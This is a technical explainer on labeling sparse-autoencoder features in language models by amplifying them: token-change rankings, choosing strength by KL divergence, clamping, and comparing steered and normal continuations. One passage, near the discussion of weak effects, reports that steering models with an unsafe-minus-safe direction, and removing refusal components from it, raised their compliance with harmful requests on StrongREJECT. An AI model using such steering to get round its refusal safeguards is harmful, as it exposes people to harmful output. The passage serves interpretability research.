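| peace | 0 | −2 | 4% | 0.3% | −3.8 |

"The" gains 0.4 logits but loses more probability than any other token, because the logits of "war" and "trade" rise more and the probabilities must add up to 1. Ranking the most lowered tokens by logits would therefore put "peace" first, while ranking them by probability would put "the" first. Only the logit ranking gives the explainer information about the feature's meaning.

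Probability changes also depend on what the model was already predicting. In the previous section, where all four tokens started at 25 percent, the same logit changes lowered the probability of "trade" to 16 percent, but here they raise it from 11 to 15 percent.

With a full vocabulary, common words would often dominate a ranking by change in probability. If the logit of a one-in-a-million token rises by 5, the token becomes about 148 times as likely but gains only about 0.015 percentage points. It would rank below "the" if the probability of "the" rose from 5 to 6 percent. Changes in logits are therefore better for identifying the concept a feature promotes.

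A list based on logits may consist of words the model still wouldn't write. In one *WriteSAE* experiment, edits moved some target tokens by 4,039 to 17,526 places in the model's ranking, but another token still ranked first. Someone who wants to know how amplification will change the text needs the probabilities or, better, a sample of the text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduce TokenChange as a measure of changing probabilities, but their procedure uses logits. Using *log* probabilities would produce the same ranking, even after averaging, because at each position a token's log probability changes by its logit change minus an amount that is the same for every token. The sign would also be more useful, since it would show whether a token becomes more or less likely. In the toy case, the log probability of "the" changes by −0.29, so the word becomes less likely.

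### Random text or text that activates the feature

Random prompts work for any feature, including one that never activates on the available text. But clamping then forces the feature on where the model would not normally use it. A feature that helps complete "trade war" may have a clear effect after "a long and costly trade" and a confusing one in the middle of a recipe.

The alternative is to use text on which the feature activates naturally. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) does this when tracing the earlier features that drive a closing-parenthesis feature. The experiment used a sample of 20 contexts in which the closing-parenthesis feature's activation was between half its maximum and its maximum. This range keeps the feature clearly active without restricting the sample to the most extreme examples.

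On such text, researchers can also *ablate* the feature, which means removing its contribution instead of amplifying it. In the same work, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly lowered the logit of the "s" that follows. Amplification is closer to what happens in steering, but ablation is the better test of what a feature normally does because it shows what the feature contributes at its natural strength. Ablation also requires no clamp value. However, it doesn't help with features that never activate, and it can understate a feature's role if other features supply the same information.

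### What averaging hides

Averaging over 1,024 positions favors effects that occur everywhere. If a feature raises "war" by 6 logits at the ten positions that concern commerce and has no effect on it elsewhere, the average gain is only about 0.06 logits. A comma that gains 0.1 logits at every position would rank higher. If enough tokens gain a little everywhere, "war" won't be among the 20 tokens that the explainer gets.

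Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what survives this kind of averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the lens's average response is

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the typical size of the response in the final residual stream, ρ_τ measures how constant the response is across later token positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ_τ and ρ_c range from 0 to 1. A direction whose effects differ between contexts has a small ρ_c. In the paper's example, a prompt announcing that "today is opposite day" changes a direction's effect.

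The average can also be unlike any of the individual changes. In the toy model with the later neuron, "war" has an average change of 1, although its actual change is always either 2.5 or −0.5.

A similar ratio would help detect this in TokenChange. For each token, a researcher could divide the absolute value of the average change by the average absolute change. "War" and "trade" both have an average change of 1 in the toy model, but the ratio is 0.67 for "war" and 1 for "trade". If the ratio is low, the researcher could group the prompts by subject and make a separate list for each group. The calculation uses logits that the researcher already has.

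Using more random text would make the average more precise, but it would still be an average across different texts. Results for the Jacobian lens suggest that the existing sample may be large enough for general effects. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens needed only ten prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens, to outperform the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. Using up to 1,000 prompts brought only modest improvements. Leaving out the first few tokens of each prompt, where the model has little context, brought no meaningful benefit.

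### When the extra run is worthwhile

Gur-Arieh and colleagues left TokenChange out of their manual comparison of 100 features because they had noticed that it and VocabProj often lead to similar descriptions. They give four examples from Gemma 2 2B. For a layer-21 feature, both descriptions are about birdwatching. For the layer-19 feature that VocabProj links to days, weeks and months, TokenChange gives time periods, "particularly weeks and weekends", but adds programming elements for building templates, so measuring the effect doesn't guarantee a cleaner list.

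This similarity is an informal observation, not backed by a count. Three of the four examples also come from layers 19 and 21 of a 26-layer model, where few layers remain to change the feature's effect. The fourth, from layer 3, is more surprising because both methods describe it in terms of storytelling or entertainment genres, even though more than 20 layers come after it.

VocabProj is usually enough for features in the last few layers. TokenChange is more useful for early and middle layers, and for any feature whose projected tokens have no common theme. It is also worth running before steering with a feature, because it measures the effect at a specific strength. The two methods usually get similar scores on the output test, so TokenChange is worth using more for these particular purposes than for better descriptions overall.

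TokenChange can also identify features that have hardly any effect, whereas VocabProj returns 50 tokens regardless of the feature's effect. Such features could be common. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) shows that in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small number of directions account for most of the average effect on the final residual stream, and the others have little effect. If the largest change in a TokenChange list is 0.02 logits, the feature should probably be described as having no clear general effect at that strength, even if the tokens share a theme. Researchers should therefore keep the sizes of the changes along with the tokens.

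### Gradients as a first-order substitute

A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as the feature's activation a increases. For a small increase δ, the change in token i's logit is approximately

Δz_i ≈ δ · ∂z_i/∂a

Apart from the final normalization, the Jacobian lens averages this kind of derivative over many contexts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to describe directions much as TokenChange does. The researchers take the inner product of a direction with each token's lens vector and report the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

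They also approximate the direction as a sum of a few lens vectors with non-negative weights. This can produce a more varied list of tokens, because once the sum includes "war", adding "War" or "wars" improves the approximation very little. However, the list doesn't directly show suppressed tokens, since the weights can't be negative.

The approximation gets worse as the change gets larger. In the toy model without the later neuron, the logits change linearly, so the gradient predicts them exactly, but its predictions for probabilities are much less accurate. For the probability table above, it predicts that "war" will gain 8 percentage points, when the actual gain is 20.5. It also predicts that "peace" will lose 10 points, although it starts with only 4. In a real model, later layers can make the logits change nonlinearly too, so TokenChange is more reliable for large amplifications.

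Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, use gradients to find the features that matter most to a particular answer. Their method, Grad-SAE, defines a feature's influence as the change in the model's score for the answer when the feature's activation is set to zero. It approximates this change by multiplying the gradient by the activation:

influence ≈ (∂score/∂a) · a

TokenChange ranks the tokens that a single feature affects, whereas Grad-SAE starts from one answer and ranks the features that contributed to it. Grad-SAE's advantage is that a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the features.

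The main test used reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had already answered correctly. Shu and colleagues zeroed selected features in layer 9 and measured the share of answers that still matched exactly. The share fell to 51 percent when they zeroed the ten features with the highest Grad-SAE scores, compared with 92 percent for the ten most active features and 98 percent for ten features with low Grad-SAE scores.

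They also tried to steer the model toward the answer to a different question about the same passage. They removed the most influential features for the original question and inserted those for the other one. With ten features, the model gave the other answer in 8 percent of cases, compared with 4.6 percent when they chose features by activation. Grad-SAE was better at finding features the model needed for its original answer than features that would make it give a chosen answer instead.

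These results support using gradients to select features, and they add to the evidence that strong activation is a poor guide to influence. They don't show that gradients produce good descriptions, because Grad-SAE creates neither token lists nor labels. Shu and colleagues don't compare each feature's gradient score with the measured effect of zeroing it, so their experiments don't show how large the approximation error is.

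## Choosing how strongly to amplify a feature

Both TokenChange and methods that generate text under amplification need a strength setting. If the setting is too low, the output barely differs from the unamplified model's and the explainer has nothing to describe. If it is too high, the text degenerates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example for a feature they describe as "purchasing activities". At a moderate setting, the model continued one prompt with a clumsy but readable passage about buying the legal ownership of a home. At twice that target strength, it answered another prompt with "comprar" (Spanish for "buy") three times, then repeated "buy" and "purchase", and then repeated "rent".

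Text like this contains the feature's top tokens and little else. It doesn't show whether the feature promotes shopping, property or just a few words, so many labels fit about equally well. Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong enough intervention can make the model produce a fixed set of logits, and that this effect is trivial to interpret. For a feature in the last layer, those logits are the VocabProj scores, because as the activation grows, the feature's direction dominates the residual stream until almost nothing else remains after normalization, and generating text then adds nothing to the token list.

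### Fixed multipliers

The simplest approach is to add the same multiple of the decoder direction for every feature. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this with features that respond to the markers a chat format puts around each message. They tried multipliers from 0 to 200 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They report that values of 15 to 50 made answers more relevant and engaging, while values above 100 led to repetition, incoherence or a switch to another language. The evaluation used only ten questions, so this range is at best a rough guide.

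A fixed multiplier also amplifies some features more than others, relative to their usual peak activation. In Llama, the strongest feature for the marker that opens a message header had an average peak activation of 4.39, and the strongest one for the word "user" had 0.61. A multiplier of 50 is therefore about 11 times the average peak of the header feature and 82 times that of the "user" feature.

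In a sample of 10,000 texts, 54 percent of the features in Li and colleagues' Llama SAE never activated above 0.5, compared with 23 percent in their Qwen SAE. The usable range of multipliers probably differs between the two models too, although Li and colleagues give one range for both. A multiplier reported for one model is therefore a poor starting point for another.

### Scaling to the size of the representation

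A better approach is to set the strength relative to the typical length of the model's own vectors at that layer:

h′ = h + c · N · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the residual-stream vector, v is the feature's direction, N is the average length of h on some reference text, and c is the setting. The original length of v no longer matters.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use this formula with weak, intermediate and strong settings. These are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 halfway through the model, and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 three-quarters of the way through. They chose the values by looking at output quality and use the same ones for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

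Even the weak settings are large interventions. If v is at right angles to h and h has average length, a setting of 1.0 makes the added vector account for half of the squared length of the result. The next normalization then shrinks the original content of the stream to about 71 percent of its size. The corresponding figure is 86 percent at a setting of 0.6 and 64 percent at 1.2.

Scaling by length makes settings easier to reuse across models, but two directions of equal length can still have very different effects on the output, so a setting that suits one may ruin the text for the other. Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced into each of many answers. For a direction that otherwise produced text about cell signaling and gene regulation, one of the concepts the language model named was "repetitive gibberish text".

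### Searching for a target KL divergence

The third option is to fix the size of the effect and search for the activation that produces it. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without amplification:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

Here q_i is token i's probability with the feature amplified and p_i is its probability without. The unit is the *nat*. In the toy model from the previous section, amplification raised "war" from 4 to 24.5 percent and "trade" from 11 to 15 percent, and it lowered "the" from 81 to 60 percent and "peace" from 4 to 0.3 percent. In that order, the four terms are

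0.443 + 0.045 − 0.178 − 0.007 ≈ 0.30 nats

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. With the unamplified distribution first, as in Paulo and colleagues' formula, the same change measures 0.24 nats. Against a target of 0.25, the toy amplification would be slightly too weak in this order and slightly too strong in the reverse order.

The difference between the two orders grows with the strength of the amplification:

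| Strength, relative to the example above | Probability of "war" | KL, amplified first | KL, unamplified first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 24.5% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.68 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 99% | 3.12 | 4.99 |

With the amplified distribution first, the KL divergence in this example can't rise above 3.21 nats, its value when the model writes nothing but "war". Once it is near that limit, large increases in strength barely change it. If the unamplified distribution comes first, the divergence keeps growing by about 2 nats for each further unit of strength.

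The amplified-first version of the divergence is also the average evidence per token that the text came from the amplified model, for an observer who knows both distributions. If the divergence stayed at 0.25 nats per token for 25 tokens, the total would be 6.25 nats, or odds of about 500 to 1. At 0.01 nats per token, the odds after 25 tokens would be only 1.3 to 1. An explainer doesn't know either distribution, so it needs a clearer signal than this observer would.

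Gur-Arieh and colleagues use target divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. They measure the divergence on a single next-token prediction and average it over open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They then let the model write up to 25 tokens per prompt. To check their choice of targets, they repeated their output test on 800 features in Gemma 2 2B with targets of 0.5 and 1. The higher targets gave similar scores but more degenerate text, so they kept the lower ones.

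The higher targets may be worse despite their similar scores. A judge can easily match a page of "purchase purchase purchase" with a description that mentions purchasing, even though the page contains less information about the feature than ordinary sentences would.

Paulo and colleagues find the strength for each feature by bisection. They keep halving an interval that contains the right value and stop when the divergence is within 10 percent of the target. In the toy model, with a target of 0.25 and a starting interval from 0 to 2, the search goes as follows:

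| Strength tried | KL, amplified first | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Lower |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | Higher |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | Higher |
| 0.875 | 0.21 | Higher |
| 0.9375 | 0.26 | Stop |

Bisection works only if the divergence rises steadily with strength. It always does in the toy model, but Paulo and colleagues found that in a real model it sometimes didn't, and the search then failed to get within the 10 percent tolerance. Trying a few widely spaced strengths first would reveal such cases.

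An average divergence can also hide large differences between prompts. Three prompts with divergences of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.65 average 0.25, but the feature does almost nothing on two of them and may ruin the text on the third. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure only one prediction per prompt, so a setting can meet the target at the start of the text and still lead to repetition 20 tokens later, when the model is continuing from its own altered output.

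Features that have almost no effect at normal levels pose a more serious problem. The search will keep raising the activation until the output changes by the required amount, and by then the change may come from general damage to the representation. Researchers should therefore record the activation the search found and compare it with the highest activation the feature reaches on ordinary text. If the first is 50 times the second, the description may have little to do with what the feature normally does.

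KL calibration is still the best of these options for comparing features, since it puts their effects on a common scale. Scaling by length takes less compute and is good enough for a first look. A fixed multiplier makes sense only for a single feature whose usual range is already known.

### Adding or clamping

Adding a constant raises a feature's activation by the same amount at every position, whereas clamping sets it to the same value at each. If the activation is 3 at one position and 0 at another, adding 5 gives 8 and 5. Clamping to 5 gives 5 at both, so the activation changes less where the feature was already active.

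For an SAE feature, clamping requires some care with the part of the vector that the SAE fails to capture. The residual-stream vector is

h = b + Σ_i a_i d_i + e

where e is the reconstruction error. Changing the activation of feature k from a_k to m, and keeping e, gives

h′ = h + (m − a_k) d_k

When Paulo and colleagues set a feature to zero, they calculate the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error from an unmodified reconstruction and add it back afterwards, so that only the chosen feature changes. If a researcher leaves out this error, the measured effect also includes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

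With an accurate SAE, that loss can be tiny. For one of Li and colleagues' Llama SAEs, replacing the vector with its reconstruction changed the output by about 0.00003 nats on average. With a poor SAE, the loss could account for much of a 0.25-nat target before the feature changed at all.

Adding doesn't require running the encoder, so it works for any direction, including one that doesn't come from an SAE. It also preserves how the feature's activation varies between positions. Clamping gives more control over the final activation, which makes that activation easier to compare with the feature's normal range.

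The choice of token positions also matters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamp the feature at every position, so the model also reads the prompt with the feature amplified. Paulo and colleagues instead cut each prompt at the first token that activates the feature, then add the feature from the last token of the shortened prompt onward. The model therefore reads almost the whole prompt normally, and amplification begins where the feature would naturally become active.

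Cutting prompts this way works only for features that activate on the available text. A strength found using one set of positions may not suit another, so the search has to use the same positions as the later generation.

### Negative values

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a positive and a negative clamp value for each KL target, which makes four settings per feature. The SAEs in their study produce only non-negative activations, so the features never take the negative clamp values in normal use.

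Clamping a feature to zero removes it, while clamping it to a negative value pushes the vector in the opposite direction, which can promote other words. In the toy model, subtracting the feature's direction once lowers "war" from 4 to 0.4 percent and raises "peace" from 4 to 34 percent. The feature itself never promotes "peace", because its activation can't be negative, but an explainer given this result might reasonably conclude that the feature is about peace.

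The printed examples suggest that negative settings often produce text with no usable theme. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature for urgent global problems, the model wrote about epidemics, a migration crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn. With negative settings, it wrote about two films from the 1990s, repeated "I don't know", and gave advice on development instructions. For the purchasing feature, the stronger negative setting produced strings of digits and code punctuation.

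These texts make up half of the evidence for each feature in that study. It is better to leave them out when labeling SAE features, or at least to mark them clearly as negative. They are worth keeping for neurons that take negative values in normal use.

### When more strength doesn't help

A weak effect can have causes other than a low setting. Hiramatsu and colleagues built a direction from the difference between a model's internal vectors on unsafe and safe answers. One would expect steering with this direction to make the model comply with harmful requests. They tested it at the intermediate setting on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores such compliance. In three of four combinations of model and layer, the score was no higher than without steering.

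They had also split the training differences into smaller components, some of which made the model refuse or call the request illegal. When they removed one such component from the direction, the score in Qwen's middle layer rose to 0.352, compared with 0.057 for the full direction and 0.018 without steering. In Llama's middle layer, it rose from 0.014 to 0.084. In the later layers, the score changed little or not at all.

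The full direction seems to have contained parts that worked against each other, at least in the middle layers, so amplifying it would have strengthened both. These were mixed directions, not single SAE features, but an imperfectly separated feature could have the same problem. If a feature's effect stays weak or changes in kind as the strength rises, its direction may need to be split further before anyone labels it.

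### Spotting a bad setting

A few quick checks catch most bad settings before the text reaches an explainer:

1. Run the amplification code with no change to the feature. The output probabilities should match the ordinary model's. If they don't, the reconstruction error or a bug is affecting the results.
2. Look at the KL divergence for each prompt, not just the average, and compare the feature's activation with its natural maximum.
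3. Count how often the most common content word appears in each text. If one word fills much of the text, or unrelated prompts get nearly identical continuations, lower the target.
4. Amplify a random direction to the same KL divergence. If its text is also broken, the target is too high for that layer.
5. Generate text at half the target. A theme that survives in readable sentences is good evidence for a label, whereas one that appears only in repetitive text supports little more than a list of promoted tokens.

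## Summarizing text generated with a feature amplified

A token list covers only the next word. To learn what a feature does to a whole answer, researchers let the model write with the feature amplified and have an explainer describe the result. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Have the model continue each prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
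3. Give the explainer both texts for each prompt, side by side.
4. Ask what the amplified texts have in common that the normal ones lack.

The explainer needs the normal texts because it can't tell from amplified text alone whether the subject, tone or format came from the feature. A paragraph about soup might come from a soup feature or from a prompt about soup.

Some systems use the same paired texts to measure how well an existing label fits, rather than to generate one. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) uses a judge prompt that contains the original context, the original continuation, the steered continuation and the name of the steering direction, and asks for a score from 1 to 100. An explainer that has to generate a label shouldn't be given a candidate in advance, because it will probably find some trace of it in the texts.

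### Prompts from text that activates the feature

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues take 64-token passages on which the feature is active, sort them by peak activation, divide them into fifths and draw eight from each fifth. They cut each of these 40 passages at the first activating token to make a prompt. They give ten prompts to the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, and use the other 30 for scoring, so a description that fits only the explainer's ten examples should score poorly.

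The explainer doesn't get any generated text. For each prompt, it gets the prompt itself and the tokens whose probability rises most under amplification, with the size of each rise. Its instructions include this worked example:

| Prompt | Largest gains in probability |
|---|---|
| "Given 4x is less than 10," | "4" (+0.11), "10" (+0.04), "40" (+0.02), "2" (+0.01) |
| "For some reason" | "one" (+0.14), "1" (+0.01), "fr" (+0.01) |
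| "insurance does not cover claims for accounts with" | "one" (+0.1), "more" (+0.02), "10" (+0.01) |

The label for this example is "numbers".

This is closer to TokenChange than to summarizing text. The main difference from TokenChange is that each prompt has its own list, so effects that depend on context aren't averaged away. For example, the token "more" would be puzzling in an averaged list, but it makes sense after "accounts with".

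The model writes up to eight tokens per prompt, with and without amplification, but only the scoring model receives these continuations. Paulo and colleagues say they gave the explainer next-token probabilities instead, to keep its prompt concise and precise. As a result, the explainer can't detect effects that take more than one token to appear, such as a change of tone. Adding short paired continuations to its prompt would be an easy extension.

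This version still needs activation data. Paulo and colleagues drop any feature that activates on fewer than 200 of their ten million tokens. In their 131,000-feature SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, about 30 percent of the features in an average layer don't activate more than 200 times. A second drawback applies when generated text is added. If a feature activates mostly on recipes, most of its prompts and their continuations will be recipes too.

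### Neutral prompts

As with TokenChange, the prompts don't have to come from text that activates the feature. The same general prompts and one set of normal continuations can be used for every feature in a model.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 20 fixed chat requests in this way. It labels average differences between a finetuned model's internal vectors and the original model's, rather than SAE features. These differences are measured on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. While the finetuned model answers the requests, the researchers add the largest multiple of a difference that leaves the answers coherent. They then give a GPT-5 agent one steered and one unsteered answer to each request, along with lists of tokens decoded from the difference, and ask it what the model was finetuned on.

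One prompt is a request for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When steered, a model finetuned on risky financial advice responded with advice to triple the risk and buy high-growth stocks. Another, finetuned to love cats, offered "a cozy cat coffee". Since nothing in the request concerns money or cats, the explainer has little reason to attribute these themes to the prompt.

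Unlike most labeling studies, this work has a known right answer, the true purpose of the finetuning. A grader compared each of the agent's descriptions with that purpose and scored the match from 1 to 5. The descriptions of the financial and cat models each got a 5. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the agent described technical culinary instruction with scientific terminology and got a 3. Its printed summary gives the subject and style but doesn't mention that the facts were false, which an explainer reading only the text would find hard to notice.

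Overall, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. These results can't be credited to the paired answers alone, because the agent also had the token lists and could question both models. The directions were also probably easy cases. The researchers suspect that these directions reflect overfitting, and mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data mostly removed them.

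Neutral prompts can fail if the model's normal answer already contains the concept. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) gives the example prompt "Complete: In Egypt, Bob rode a". Without steering, Llama continued with a camel crossing the desert. With steering, it wrote that Bob rode a camel. Because the camel is in both texts, an explainer looking for differences would discard it and might report that the feature shortens sentences.

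Questions with a firm default answer leave more room for change. When the same researchers steered Gemma with a desert direction, it switched from "no" to "yes" on 11 of 12 questions such as whether a piano is found in the desert. These switches could also come from a general tendency to agree, so the set should include questions where the feature would favor "no".

The opposite problem arises when researchers suppress a feature. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), a study of steering in text summarization, found no measurable change from steering against toxicity, because the source texts contained almost none.

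A mixed set of prompts reduces both risks. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used three introspective questions, such as what question fascinates the model, and three practical requests, for a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tire. They amplified a feature in Llama 3.1 8B associated with describing AI capabilities and related science. The feature's vocabulary appeared in 50 to 80 percent of the answers to the practical requests, and most of those answers contained no repetition. Mentions of consciousness in a soup recipe are much better evidence about a feature than mentions of it in an answer about what fascinates the model.

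### Inferring a concept, then testing and filtering it

Hiramatsu and colleagues built a complete pipeline around paired answers. They first train a very small SAE, with 16 features, on the differences between a model's internal vectors on two datasets, such as biomedical questions and general instructions. Each feature should represent one way the datasets differ.

To label a feature, they take ten general instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a benchmark for chat models, and have the model answer each one with and without the feature's direction added. Answers can be up to 128 tokens long. GPT-5.4 then compares the two sets and infers the concept. At this stage the labels are only candidates, and three filters follow:

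1. Language-model judges decide whether the label is relevant to the dataset the direction came from.
2. The model answers 128 new instructions with the direction added, and a judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it fits the label. The average has to exceed 1.
3. A panel of judges looks at all the remaining labels together and votes for a set without duplicates. A label needs more than half of the votes.

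The researchers ran this on two datasets, two models and two layers per model, which gave 128 candidate directions. Of these, 36 remained, with two to seven from each SAE.

The other 92 may still have had describable effects. The relevance filter drops any label unrelated to the dataset, so with biomedical data it would probably drop the label for a direction that reliably made the model write in bullet points. Someone labeling a general-purpose SAE should leave this filter out. The duplicate filter may not be useful there either, since two features can have the same effect on output but activate on different text.

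Filtering also makes the surviving labels look better. To measure this effect, Hiramatsu and colleagues ran the same pipeline on randomly chosen differences from the SAE's training data instead of SAE features. Only 13 of 128 survived. A judge named concepts for 128 separate answers per survivor, and the researchers measured consistency by how similar those concepts were. In five of the seven settings that had survivors, the surviving random differences were more consistent than the average difference between the datasets. Some of the apparent quality therefore comes from discarding the failures, although the SAE features were more consistent than the random differences in six of the seven settings.

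These per-answer concepts also show why the explainer needs several pairs at once. For one direction in Qwen2.5 7B, the judge named liver cirrhosis ten times, diabetes eight times and cancer seven times. An explainer given only one pair could easily conclude that the direction was about cirrhosis. Given ten pairs, GPT-5.4 described it as clinical discussion of diseases and medical complications, which fits nearly all of the answers.

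The pipeline's main weakness is that it relies on language models at every stage. One model writes the labels and others score them. Hiramatsu and colleagues have no human labels for comparison and don't report how often the judges agree. If the explainer and the judges make the same mistake, the held-out instructions won't reveal it.

### What full text adds to a token list

Some labels from this pipeline, such as "Frequent use of the word 'patients'", could just as well have come from a token list. Others describe how the model approaches a subject. "Frames the topic as a medical condition" can apply to an answer on almost any topic, and the words that express this framing change with the topic.

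The refusal components from the previous section illustrate this. One makes the model claim that the request is illegal or prohibited. Another makes it give a "broad, generic overview" that avoids the precise details the user asked for, and a third makes it omit those details. VocabProj might hint at the first component with words such as "illegal", but it cannot identify the other two because they are defined by missing content, which an explainer can detect only if it has the request.

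Generated text can also reveal a change in voice. In Gemma 2 2B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with a feature whose activating text suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer" with comparisons to humans. When they subtracted its direction, the model began to use a collective voice, with phrases such as "our ability to generate human-like text". This voice appeared in 5.6 percent of normal answers and in all of the steered ones. A token list containing "we" and "our" would fit many features, including one for company announcements or sports reports, whereas the generated text shows whom "we" refers to. Because this effect came from subtracting the direction, it may not occur when the feature is active in normal use.

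Format and organization are visible only over a longer stretch of text. In the examples in *MetaSteer* (2026), steering changes the wording, tone, formatting and structure of answers that still generally follow the instruction. An explainer prompted only to identify the *topic* a feature introduces may overlook a switch from paragraphs to headings, or describe it as a change of subject.

A change of language is easy to spot in generated text. VocabProj can miss such a change because of an instruction about ignoring foreign words, which this method does not use. But very strong amplification can also make the model switch languages, so a label like "writes in Spanish" needs support from text generated at lower amplification.

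### An invented example

The following continuations are invented. They are for a feature that makes the model expect things to go badly.

| Prompt | Normal continuation | Amplified continuation |
|---|---|---|
| To keep bread fresh, | store it in a paper bag and eat it within three days. | store it in a paper bag, though it will be stale by tomorrow whatever you do. |
| The soup was too salty, so | I added a potato and let it simmer. | I added a potato, which never works, and we ate it anyway. |
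| On Sunday we picked apples and | made two pies for the neighbors. | made two pies that nobody was going to finish. |

The normal continuations serve as a control. An explainer that gets only the three amplified continuations might write "home cooking", since food is the most obvious thing they share. But the normal continuations are also about food, so food can't be what the feature added. A good summary of what it did add is "expects things to turn out badly".

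The three pairs still don't rule out the label "disappointing food". Testing it requires prompts about something other than food. If "The train to the coast" continues with "leaves at nine" normally and with "leaves at nine, if it leaves at all" under amplification, that label is too narrow.

A token list would help only a little here. It might contain "though", "never" and "nobody", and an explainer could reasonably infer from these that the feature promotes negation.

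### Errors in the summaries

Paired texts reduce the problem of *prompt topics* but don't eliminate it. Hiramatsu and colleagues' judge had the unsteered answer for every instruction, but for a direction about cell signaling it still named "valid IP address regex" as the added concept in one answer and "epithelial cells in pearl formation" in another. For a direction about medical treatment, its concepts included "laundry detergent dosing" and "use of spaghetti in medical procedures". The IP address concept is just the subject of the request. The other three mix the subject of the request with biology or medicine, which came from the feature. Several mixtures on unrelated subjects are useful evidence for the explainer, because only the part that comes from the feature recurs.

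*Sampling noise* is a problem because models usually choose each token at random from their predicted probabilities, so two normal continuations of one prompt will differ. An explainer asked for differences will therefore find some. Suppose there are 100 themes it might notice, each appearing independently in 10 percent of ordinary texts. With three prompts and a feature that has no effect, about two themes will appear in at least two of the amplified texts and none of the normal ones. With ten prompts, the chance that any of the 100 themes appears in seven or more of the amplified texts is less than 0.1 percent.

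*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three prompts per feature, with random sampling. GPT-5.1 then rates how steering changed the text's relation to an expected concept, on a scale of 1 to 5 where 3 means no difference. Three prompts are reasonable in that study because it samples 300 features per SAE and reports only aggregate results, but they would be a weak basis for labeling any one feature.

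Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but it leaves only one continuation per prompt, and a trivial change early on can still change the rest of the text. A better control is to generate a second normal continuation for each prompt and give the explainer the two normal sets without telling it that neither was amplified. If it confidently describes a difference between them, its descriptions of amplified text need more evidence.

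*General degradation* can be hard to recognize because damaged text may still be grammatical and have a theme. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature in Qwen3 1.7B whose activation-based label was "AI self-disclaimer". Without amplification, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about itself included a disclaimer, such as a statement that it is a language model. With the feature amplified, this fell to 34.4 percent, and the model described itself as deep in contemplation.

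A standard check for repeated words and very short answers flagged none of the amplified texts. But only 12 of 96 passed a stricter test, which allows no repeated five-word sequence and requires more than 60 percent of the words to be distinct. Without amplification, 89 of 96 passed. Most of the amplified texts later repeated phrases about pondering the nature of self-examination. An explainer might well write "contemplative voice", which would be partly right, but it should add that the voice rarely lasts for a whole answer.

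Damage from a large added vector can also produce labels that sound like behaviors. When Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated their pipeline with a different random seed, one direction in Qwen2.5 7B got the label "Fabricated factual details". The direction may produce a specific tendency to invent facts, or the model may invent them because the added vector has displaced some of the information it was using. The omitted details in the refusal labels are ambiguous in the same way.

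Random directions can help show whether a label describes a feature or only the effect of disturbing the model, but they aren't a neutral baseline. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added 50 of them to Qwen3, scaled to change the residual stream's length and direction as much as their strongest single-feature steering did. The model mostly stayed on task, but the content of its answers changed. When asked what fascinates it, the model wrote about the origin of the universe, the philosophy of mathematics or puzzles. An explainer could easily find a theme in some of these answers, so it is worth putting a few random directions through the whole labeling process. If their labels are as specific and as consistent across prompts as those of real features, the process is describing the effect of disturbing the model.

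The last error is to mistake a consequence of the feature's effect for the effect itself. *Beyond Multiple Choice* reports that steering summaries toward positive sentiment occasionally made the model invent happy events that weren't in the source text, and steering toward negative sentiment led it to invent unpleasant details. If one positive summary mentions a wedding and another a promotion, an explainer might label the feature "life milestones", when the feature only made the tone more cheerful and the model then invented events to match.

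Short continuations limit this error because they leave less room for consequences. The eight tokens that Paulo and colleagues generate are too few for the model to invent a wedding, but they are also too few to show most changes in format or stance. Labeling the feature from the first sentence and then again from the full answer would separate its initial effect from the consequences. If the first label is "cheerful tone" and the second is "life milestones", the tone appeared before the milestones.

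### Image generators

Paired comparisons can be controlled more strictly for images than for text. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt. *D-Scope* (2026) generates each image with and without the added direction, keeping the prompt, starting noise and sampling settings the same, so the direction is the only difference between the two runs. Text generation has no real equivalent, because after the first changed token the model is continuing a different text.

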